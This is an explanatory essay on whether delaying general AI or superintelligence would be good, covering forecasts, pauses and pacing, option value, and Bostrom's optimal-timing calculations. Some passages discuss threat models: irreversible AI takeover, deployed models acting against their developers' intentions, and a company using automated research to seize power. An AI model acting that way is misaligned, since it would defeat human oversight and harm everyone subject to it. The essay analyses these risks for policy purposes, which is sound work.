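# Whether delaying general artificial intelligence would be good

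## The question and the terms it needs

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as capable people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build general AI within the next decade, and nobody knows what will happen once they do. Medicine and science might advance faster than they ever have. People might lose control of the systems, or a small group might use them to gain control of everyone else. Is it better for such systems to arrive later or sooner? If later is better, could governments hold them back, as they have partly held back the spread of nuclear weapons?

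### What would arrive, and how soon

Most writers call general AI "AGI", but they define it differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, requires a system to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) requires only the level of the median person on most mental tasks. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on the definition. In one survey discussed in the RAND report, AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

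Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligent system as one that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system might need only a tenth of the time. The gap between general AI and superintelligence could be short, since software can be copied perfectly and a general AI could do AI research itself, but it could also be long. Some proposals would allow general AI and delay only superintelligence.

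As of December 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) finish software jobs that would take a skilled person days. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines that AI moved from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI has also solved major open problems in mathematics. One proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another, which a computer has checked, settles the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does some of the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar number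 of days. Genewein and colleagues still do not count current models as general AI, because the models' abilities are superhuman in many respects but not yet broad enough.

Some people therefore think the question concerns the next year or two. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. Sarma and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, some heads of leading laboratories placed general AI one to four years away. If they are right, a delay that governments begin to negotiate in 2029 would come too late, but there is time to build institutions first if the researchers' estimate of 2047 is closer.

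### Why the date is partly a choice

AI progress depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, and on methods that get more out of it. Genewein and colleagues break the growth into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these factors multiply "effective compute" by roughly eleven each year.

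The factor of 2.5 in that product depends on spending, which boards and investors decide every year. If spending stayed flat and the other two factors continued unchanged, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the growth that now takes twelve months would take about nineteen. Governments can also influence the pace. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, argues that the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation.

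When general AI arrives is only partly a matter of choice, for two reasons. First, progress may stall on its own. Genewein and colleagues think the present approach may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Second, no single developer sets the date. A developer's or country's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI down, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leading country stopped alone for longer than that, it would mostly change which country builds general AI first.

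### Kinds of delay

Delay means any policy that makes general AI or superintelligence arrive later than it otherwise would. People use "delay" and similar words for very different actions.

The mildest form of delay is a company's refusal to release a finished model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety. The public gets such a model late or never, but its developers keep the model and whatever they learned from building it, so withholding it need not delay general AI at all.

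Slowing work on an unfinished model is a broader kind of delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work that August after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI then reviewed its research workloads one at a time and let some resume under tighter controls. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not slow its development, and had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue.

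A pause is a delay in which the development of stronger systems stops for a limited time. In the AI Futures Project's version, a government would order every company in the country to use all its compute to serve customers, leaving none for training new models. The group regards this as a stopgap and acknowledges that it would not stop all progress. Companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. An overhang is the unused compute or better methods that build up during a pause, which could cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

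Pacing slows the rate at which AI becomes more capable without stopping development. The AI Futures Project offers several ways to do it:

- Companies must devote at least, say, 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish.
- Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Companies must keep the risk they create below a ceiling, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

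An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

IFP's complaint that "pacing" is vague is somewhat justified. IFP itself defines it as companies moving staff and compute away from the most dangerous automated research once that research crosses a set threshold. Under that definition, a "paced" AI industry could still improve its models much faster than it does today. Supporting pacing is also not the same as supporting a pause. Fortune (2026) noted that the AI company employees who called for the tools to pace development in July 2026 were not asking any company to slow down yet.

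A halt is a stop with no fixed end, and its advocates usually want it to be international. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a less drastic plan by the AI Futures Project to put off superintelligence until 2040. Any agreement between rivals raises the problem of verification, or checking that the parties are keeping it, which doesn't arise when a company shelves its own model.

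### What nobody knows

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. The largest unknown is whether developers will manage to align systems more capable than themselves. The AI Futures Project, in what it stresses is only an example, puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at around 40% if American regulation slows them as much as it can while keeping them ahead of China. Those numbers are guesses. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and the value of extra time depends heavily on that.

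Solving alignment would not settle who controls the AI systems. An aligned AI does what its developer wants, and the developer may want power. IFP describes how a company could gain it. The company automates its own research, its in-house models become far more capable than the ones it sells, and it gains an advantage in commerce, hacking or persuasion that no outsider can match. IFP calls this scenario speculative. A delay that helps with alignment might do nothing to prevent it, and could make it worse if the delay binds everyone except one government's favoured project.

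Estimates of the benefits differ just as widely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. He also argues that waiting is itself dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, old age and other causes. Genewein and colleagues are more guarded, warning that even superintelligence might fail to cure ageing. They also leave room for the view that general AI will be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet or the smartphone. If that view is correct, delay would give up smaller benefits and guard against a smaller danger.

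AI that does AI research could speed up progress through a feedback loop, in which each model helps to build a better one sooner. In the AI Futures Project's example, eighteen months pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top experts at virtually everything. But each further advance may also be harder to find than the last, and no one can tell yet which effect will be stronger. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

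### State risk and step risk

Bostrom compares the choice about superintelligence to that of a patient with a bad heart who needs a dangerous operation. Every week without surgery carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and the weeks add up. This is a state risk, a danger that builds up with the time spent in a given condition. The operation could also kill the patient. This is a step risk, a danger that comes with moving from one condition to the next, however long the move takes. Postponing the operation adds to the risk of a heart attack and does not by itself change the risk of surgery, but it makes sense if something improves in the meantime, such as the surgeon's skill.

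EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It gives asteroids as a typical state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. In Gan's model, AI poses both kinds. Training a stronger AI model, whose properties nobody yet knows, poses a step risk. An AI model already in service poses a state risk, because the longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing down therefore spreads the same steps over more months, which adds to the state risk.

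A hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe or a death happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the hazard is 0.01 a month while the world waits, and that the step to superintelligence adds 0.20 to H whenever it happens.

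| | Waiting | Step | Total H | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step after one year | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 27% |
| Step after two years | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Step after two years, with safety work that cuts the step to 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 25% |

The second year of delay adds 0.12 to the risk. If the monthly hazard stays constant, that year is worthwhile only if the work done in it reduces the step risk by more than 0.12.

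Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, agree that changing the date of a risky experiment does not change its risk, provided that the risk does not depend on how many other experiments are running at the same time. If haste makes a step more dangerous, going slower directly reduces the risk. A permanent halt differs from a pause because a step that is never taken carries no risk. It would remove the step risk of superintelligence, but it would also give up the benefits and leave the world permanently exposed to state risks such as war and engineered disease.

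### Whose lives count

How bad a delay would be also depends on whose interests count, and Bostrom distinguishes two standards. The person-affecting view judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. By this standard, a delay is bad because some people die before the cures arrive, and a catastrophe is bad because everyone now living loses the rest of their years. The impersonal view also counts the lives of all possible future people. Preventing existential catastrophe then matters more than almost anything else, so even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it slightly reduces the probability of catastrophe.

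### How much each kind of evidence can bear

Nobody has delayed general AI and observed the result, so all the evidence is indirect, and some of it deserves more trust than the rest. Economic models and calculations of the best date show exactly what follows from assumptions they cannot test. Gan's model gives a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and 8% under one policy that puts spare compute into safety research, but its inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Such work is most useful for finding which assumption reverses the answer. Experiments on present AI systems provide actual measurements, but those systems are weaker than the ones at issue. For predicting what governments will do, the record of nuclear weapons and other restrained technologies is better evidence than any model, although the cases are few and missiles are harder to copy than programs. Claims about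 verification equipment should meet a stricter standard, because engineers can build the equipment now and try to cheat it. Forecasts and surveys are good evidence of what informed people believe, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. Sarma and colleagues found that the field lacks past forecasts to check its methods against, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

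## What uncertainty by itself implies about waiting

Informed people disagree widely about how dangerous general AI is, so an argument for or against delay that needed no estimate of the danger would be very useful. Whether ignorance favours waiting depends on what happens during the wait, though many people think ignorance alone is a reason to wait. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody knows how to define general AI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it or survive it. Nobody knows how much harm a delay would do, either.

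### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting has an extra value when one choice is irreversible and more information is coming. The standard example is wild land, which an owner can build on later but cannot restore after building. Economists call this extra value option value, or quasi-option value.

Here is the same problem with superintelligence in place of the building, using invented numbers. There is an 80% chance that superintelligence is safe and worth 10 in each of two periods, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and worth −30 in each. Once it exists, nobody can switch it off. A world without it gets 0. Building superintelligence right away has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period. If the world waits and researchers find out whether it is safe, the world builds it only if it is, which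 gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second period.

| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait and learn which kind it is | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait and learn, but the wait does permanent damage worth 5 | −5 | 8 | 3 |

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) defines option value as the gap between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it. If B is the benefit of building in the second period, the gap is E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0), where E is the expected value. In the example it is 8 − 2 = 6. It can never be negative, because someone who will know B before choosing does at least as well on average as someone who must choose without knowing it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

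Waiting can be worse than building now even when its option value is positive. Waiting gives up a payoff of 2 in the first period, so the information gained must be worth more than that. Suppose researchers have a test that always passes safe systems but catches only some dangerous ones. Waiting is then better than building now only if the test catches more than a third of the dangerous ones.

In the last row of the table, the wait itself does permanent damage, for instance because a war breaks out that superintelligence would have prevented. The advantage of waiting can then disappear even if researchers learn everything they hoped to. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a similar problem in climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. *Deep Learning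 for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise on the same conflict. Waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is best when learning is slow and tipping points are close.

Option value may also be small in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

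### Whether waiting brings information

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that people learn how risky a new technology is simply as time passes. In their model the technology may or may not lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes the disaster less likely, however few industries use the technology. Some industries that adopt it will be unable to stop using it. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that the disaster will not happen. It can even be best to adopt a technology more slowly if it promises faster growth, provided that its harms grow along with its powers, because a short delay then loses little compared with the benefits still to come, while a disaster would do more damage.

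Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms show up only when people use the technology. In the example above, people would then learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth 2. If they could also switch the system off after the first period, building now would be worth 2 + 8 = 10, because they would find out which kind they had and keep it only if it was safe.

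If nobody can switch the technology off, partial adoption does best. Gans assumes that the chance of exposing a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. With the numbers above, adopting it in two-thirds of the economy is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for adopting it everywhere and 2 for waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding when to install AI, also treats small trials as an alternative to waiting or fully committing.

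Gans has a good point about the harms he mainly discusses, such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks. Keeping chatbots in a laboratory would have revealed little about how they affect people. His argument is much weaker for superintelligence, because a society that loses control of it may never get to use what it learned. Together, the two models imply that people should use and study existing AI systems while being slower to build much stronger ones. It is unclear how much people can learn about the stronger systems from the existing ones.

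Regulators may not know which of these assumptions is right. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case, whatever developers learn. That rule leaves developers free up to a hard limit, which moves only when the regulator's own evidence changes. The limit is meant to guard against weak optimism. If a technology's harms are rare and enormous, each month without harm makes a developer slightly more confident, and the developer continues even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Without a hard limit, the losses in their model have no upper bound. Their argument supports a cap more than a pause, because development can continue below the limit.

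### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn uncertainty directly into policy. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, written by scientists, officials and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

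Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, agrees that regulators need not wait for proof of harm. He objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he thinks "leads in no direction at all", because regulating an activity creates risks just as leaving it alone does. A government that applied the strong version to general AI would have to forbid building it, since it might kill everyone, and also forbid delaying it, since people would die of diseases that it might have cured. According to Sunstein, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they tend to think of nature as harmless. They may therefore give more weight to an AI disaster, which would be a new loss, than to deaths from old age, which are part of the existing order.

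The obvious reply is that the two risks are not equally bad. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Almost anyone would refuse, because the wait is so short and harmless. If one of the relatives were bleeding to death, accepting a 1% risk could be reasonable. The disagreement about delaying general AI is largely about how harmful the wait would be, and the precautionary principle can't settle that.

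The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the further problem that nothing in the principle determines whether a regulator should assess each new AI model separately or the whole series together. A single model may add very little risk and bring large benefits, so a cautious regulator would approve it. The same regulator might find the total risk of the series far too high. If each of thirty releases carried a 1% chance of disaster, the series would carry a 26% chance. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series. Doing so does seem better, because anyone who approves one release can foresee the next. Still, companies and governments usually decide one release at a time.

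### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with an argument that seems to favor haste. The cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling these stars would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

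Bostrom then compares this loss with the risk that nobody ever settles the stars. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the good future lasts a billion years, delaying it by ten million years loses 1% of it, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Reducing the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom concludes that, on the impersonal view, safety should come before speed whenever the two conflict.

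By this calculation, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one part in a hundred million, but a mistake if it raises the risk by that amount, whatever its other benefits. The argument gives a reason to reduce the risk, but it doesn't show that delay would do so.

It also depends on several assumptions:

- Future lives would be good, and their value adds up without limit.
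- A good life counts equally whenever it happens, or nearly so.
- People, or their descendants, really could settle a large part of the universe.
- Once humanity has got through the present dangers, it stays reasonably safe.
- A catastrophe leaves nothing of comparable value behind.

Some utilitarians (who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce) deny the last assumption in the case of AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own. If those systems had experiences and their lives went well, most of the future's value might survive. Nobody knows whether they would have experiences or good lives, and the prospect would comfort very few of the people being replaced.

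Bostrom says that the conclusion changes under the person-affecting view, on which people now alive have a reason to want speed as well as safety. He returned to the conflict between speed and safety in his 2026 paper, with detailed calculations.

### How the ten million years shrink

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that the risk of extinction will fall in later centuries. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity will probably die out soon whatever happens now. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01v/r, or 5% of a century, which is five years instead of ten million.

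This result is awkward for people who think existential risk is high, because the higher the continuing risk, the less surviving this century helps. Thorstad also considers the case where the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is then worth 4.5 centuries, which is a lot but not astronomical. The best way to defend Bostrom's conclusion is to suppose that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk afterwards. Thorstad thinks the evidence for this is poor.

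*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the continuing risk might be much lower than critics suppose, and that nobody can be very confident that humanity won't last a billion years. Low estimates of the risk have the most effect on humanity's expected lifespan. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect another 1,000 years. At 0.01% it can expect 10,000. Someone who finds the two risks equally likely should expect 5,500 years, as if the risk were about 0.018% a year, which is much closer to the lower estimate than to the higher one. The reply seems correct and restores much of the value of reducing risk, but it makes the answer depend on guesses about the risk in the year 10,000.

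Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose someone gives each later year 0.1% less weight than the one before, because it matters less or because it may never come. A ten-year delay then loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about ten years. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the same reduction justifies about one year. Many philosophers deny that something matters less merely because it happens later. It is more reasonable to discount because a future spread across the galaxies may turn out to be impossible, and some people would ignore such a speculative prospect entirely.

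The most troubling reply is that nobody can tell which actions make the distant future better, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. The mild form is harmless because any act that might cause a disaster in a thousand years is just as likely to prevent one, so the possibilities cancel out. Hilary Greaves has pointed out a harder form, in which there are serious reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Delaying general AI fits her description, since it might give safety researchers the time they need or hand the technology to a more reckless government. Bostrom's argument is especially vulnerable to doubts about whether a policy raises or lowers risk, because it makes tiny changes in risk matter so much. These doubts count equally against speeding up, and they weaken the case for any large intervention that cannot be reversed.

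### The order in which technologies arrive

Delaying all technologies equally might achieve little, because the order in which they arrive may matter more than the date of any one of them. Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

Suppose that superintelligence and some new biological technology each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the biological technology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 19%. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it might protect against the biological danger, which would leave a total risk of 10%. This is an argument against delaying AI without also delaying the biological technology. Delaying only AI would still be safer if the extra time reduced the AI risk by enough to offset the risk of facing the biological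 danger without superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, discusses two other cases, faster computer chips and brain emulation (copying a human brain in software). Faster chips are probably bad for safety because they bring machine intelligence sooner, let developers build it by brute force without understanding it, and help small, less careful projects catch up. Emulations might be easier to understand than artificial minds, so it might be safer if they came first. But humanity would then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, and emulation research might accidentally produce a poorly understood brain-like AI. It is therefore hard to say which order is better.

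Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an approach in 2023 called "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and he prefers ones that don't concentrate power. His approach is appealing because much of it would be worth doing whether general AI arrives in two years or in twenty. It also doesn't require every country to stop developing AI at the same time.

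But many technologies can both reduce and increase danger. A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender, and methods that make AI systems follow instructions also make them more profitable, which attracts money for building stronger ones. Defences also take time to install, so Buterin's approach can add to the case for delay rather than replace it.

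### What can go wrong during the wait

Other dangers continue while the world waits, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might remove some of them. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction, that safety work cuts this risk by a tenth every year, and that other causes of extinction add 0.1% a year until superintelligence ends them. Waiting another year then lowers the total risk until the risk from building superintelligence is down to about 1%, which takes just under thirty years. If the other causes add 1% a year, waiting stops helping when the risk from building superintelligence reaches about 9%, after seven or eight years.

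The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that safety work keeps making progress. If it stalls, every further year of waiting does harm, because people remain exposed to other dangers such as war and disease. The second is that superintelligence would protect people from those dangers. If it wouldn't, they are the same with or without it and give no reason to hurry.

There is no reliable figure for the background risk. *High risk, low reward* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. That is roughly 0.2% a year, but it includes the risk from AI, so the risk from everything else must be lower.

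*Superintelligence 27* gives a more speculative reason to think the background risk is high. Astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so something may stop nearly all of them before they spread through space. That obstacle is probably not AI that takes over and expands, since astronomers could see that too. It may be some other disaster that lies ahead of humanity. But it may equally lie in the past, for instance if life very rarely begins, and then the lack of visible civilisations is no reason to develop AI sooner.

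Waiting also keeps a choice open only if somebody can end the wait. In the two-period example, a permanent ban would be worth 0, while building at once would be worth 4. The ban would be better only if the risk were higher. With a 30% chance that superintelligence is dangerous, for example, building it would have an expected value of −2 per period. Uncertainty by itself therefore favours waiting only if the wait can be ended and brings useful information or protection. The case for a permanent halt, like the case for going as fast as possible, needs an estimate of the risk.

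## Calculations of the best date for people now alive

People who disagree about the risk can still calculate the best date for each level of risk. Bostrom did this in his 2026 paper, taking a person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who already exist. In many of his models, it is best to wait between a few months and a few years and then launch superintelligence, even if it still has a considerable chance of killing everyone. He doesn't claim that this view is the whole truth about ethics, but its implications are worth knowing because many people want to hurry in the hope of curing disease and old age.

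### Surgery and Russian roulette

Some critics of AI development, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that refusing to play Russian roulette keeps a person safe, but refusing to build superintelligence does not, since people will die anyway, most of them within a few decades. He therefore prefers the comparison with a heart patient who needs a dangerous operation. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

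But unlike deaths from old age, a launch that killed everyone would leave no children or civilisation behind. A heart patient also risks only their own life. The comparison works if all that matters is how long and how well the people now alive will live, as Bostrom assumes for the purposes of the paper.

On this view, the harm of delay starts with the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year of delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Safety researchers might easily achieve that reduction if the risk is 30%, but they can't if it is already below 0.8%.

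### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

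(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. If people could expect 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, a gain of only 20 years over what they could expect without superintelligence, the limit would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good as life now.

The widely discussed 97% figure is little help in choosing a date, because hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. A patient who would accept a 90% risk rather than go without an operation should still wait a month if a much better surgeon will be available by then.

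### The best time to launch

Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety work continues. His formula uses four quantities:

- p₀ is the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were launched today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). A reduction of 10% a year means r = 0.105.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
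- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the launch happens after t years, the expected number of years that people have left is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The part before the plus sign is the life people have while they wait. The rest is the life they have afterwards, which they get only if they survive until the launch and the launch succeeds. E(t) is highest at

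t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the expression is 2.7 and the best wait is a little over nine years. If the risk starts at 20% instead, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5% there is no wait.

Whenever it is best to wait, the risk remaining at launch is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 19% with these numbers. The starting risk affects only the length of the wait. If it is 99%, the best wait is sixteen years, and the risk at launch is still 19%. At that level, another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by about two percentage points. That gain is about the same size as the loss from delay, because 2.5% of people would die during the year and each of them would have had an 81% chance of a very long life.

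The figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, as some readers complained, but a larger one would hardly change the timing. Even if people stopped dying after a successful launch, the accepted risk would still be about 19%. A much smaller figure would change the timing. If people could expect to live only 60 years after the launch, the accepted risk would be about 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% would be nearly twenty years.

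How quickly safety work reduces the risk matters even more, and nobody knows the rate. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by 50% a year, the best wait is about four years, because the risk soon becomes small. If safety work reduces it by only 1% a year, the best policy is to launch immediately despite the 50% risk, because people would otherwise die of old age while waiting. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has reason to doubt at least one of its assumptions.

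Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate does look wrong. A rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of a delay, more than three times the actual number. His rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die old, so fewer people would die in the early years of a delay than his formula implies. With today's actual death rate of about 0.8%, the accepted risk would be about 6% instead of 19%. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so for waits of ten or twenty years the right figure is probably in between. This correction favours longer delays than those in Bostrom's tables.

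### Counting only extinction

Bostrom cites a simpler rule that Binder proposed in 2021, which suits the impersonal view better. Binder's model leaves out individual deaths and measures only whether humanity survives. Let λ be the yearly hazard rate of extinction from causes other than AI, which superintelligence would remove. Waiting is best while the chance of a successful launch is growing, in percentage terms, faster than λ. If safety work reduces the AI risk at a steady rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r).

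This is almost the same as Bostrom's result, with the hazard of extinction in place of the death rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year. The wait from a starting risk of 50% is then about 38 years, compared with nine under Bostrom's formula. The assumptions about AI are the same in both calculations, and the gap of almost thirty years comes entirely from the difference in what is counted as a loss.

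The rule also shows why a government might launch AI earlier than is good for everyone else. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might put its own yearly hazard at 1% and would accept an AI risk of about 9% instead of 1%. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore do harm if it lowered the risk enough to tempt such a government but not enough to make the launch good for humanity.

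### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds other considerations to his model. The table gives the waits he finds best when safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life afterwards is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
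| Also, people are averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years in the present, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18, so there is much less to gain from a launch. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk and safety progress of 1% a year, it becomes best to wait 29 years instead of launching at once.

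If life after the launch is also better, impatient people have a reason to hurry, because they want that life soon. When it is twice as good, the accepted risk rises to about 25%, and the world with 1% progress should once again launch immediately. But however good life becomes, the accepted risk never exceeds 34% with these numbers, because above that level another year of safety work adds more to the chance of reaching the better life than deaths and impatience take away.

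Risk aversion, by contrast, favors a later date. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted length raised to the power 0.74, so that doubling the length makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. The exponent comes from studies of how people value longer life, but it may be a poor guide to what people would want here, because no one has ever had to choose between an ordinary lifespan and one of several centuries. Jones's economic model of AI and growth is also highly sensitive to assumptions about risk aversion.

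### Who would want to hurry

The best date is earlier for old people than for young people. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's basic formula someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, and someone with 10 years left about four months. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

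Many philosophers and economists think that policy should give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier date. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

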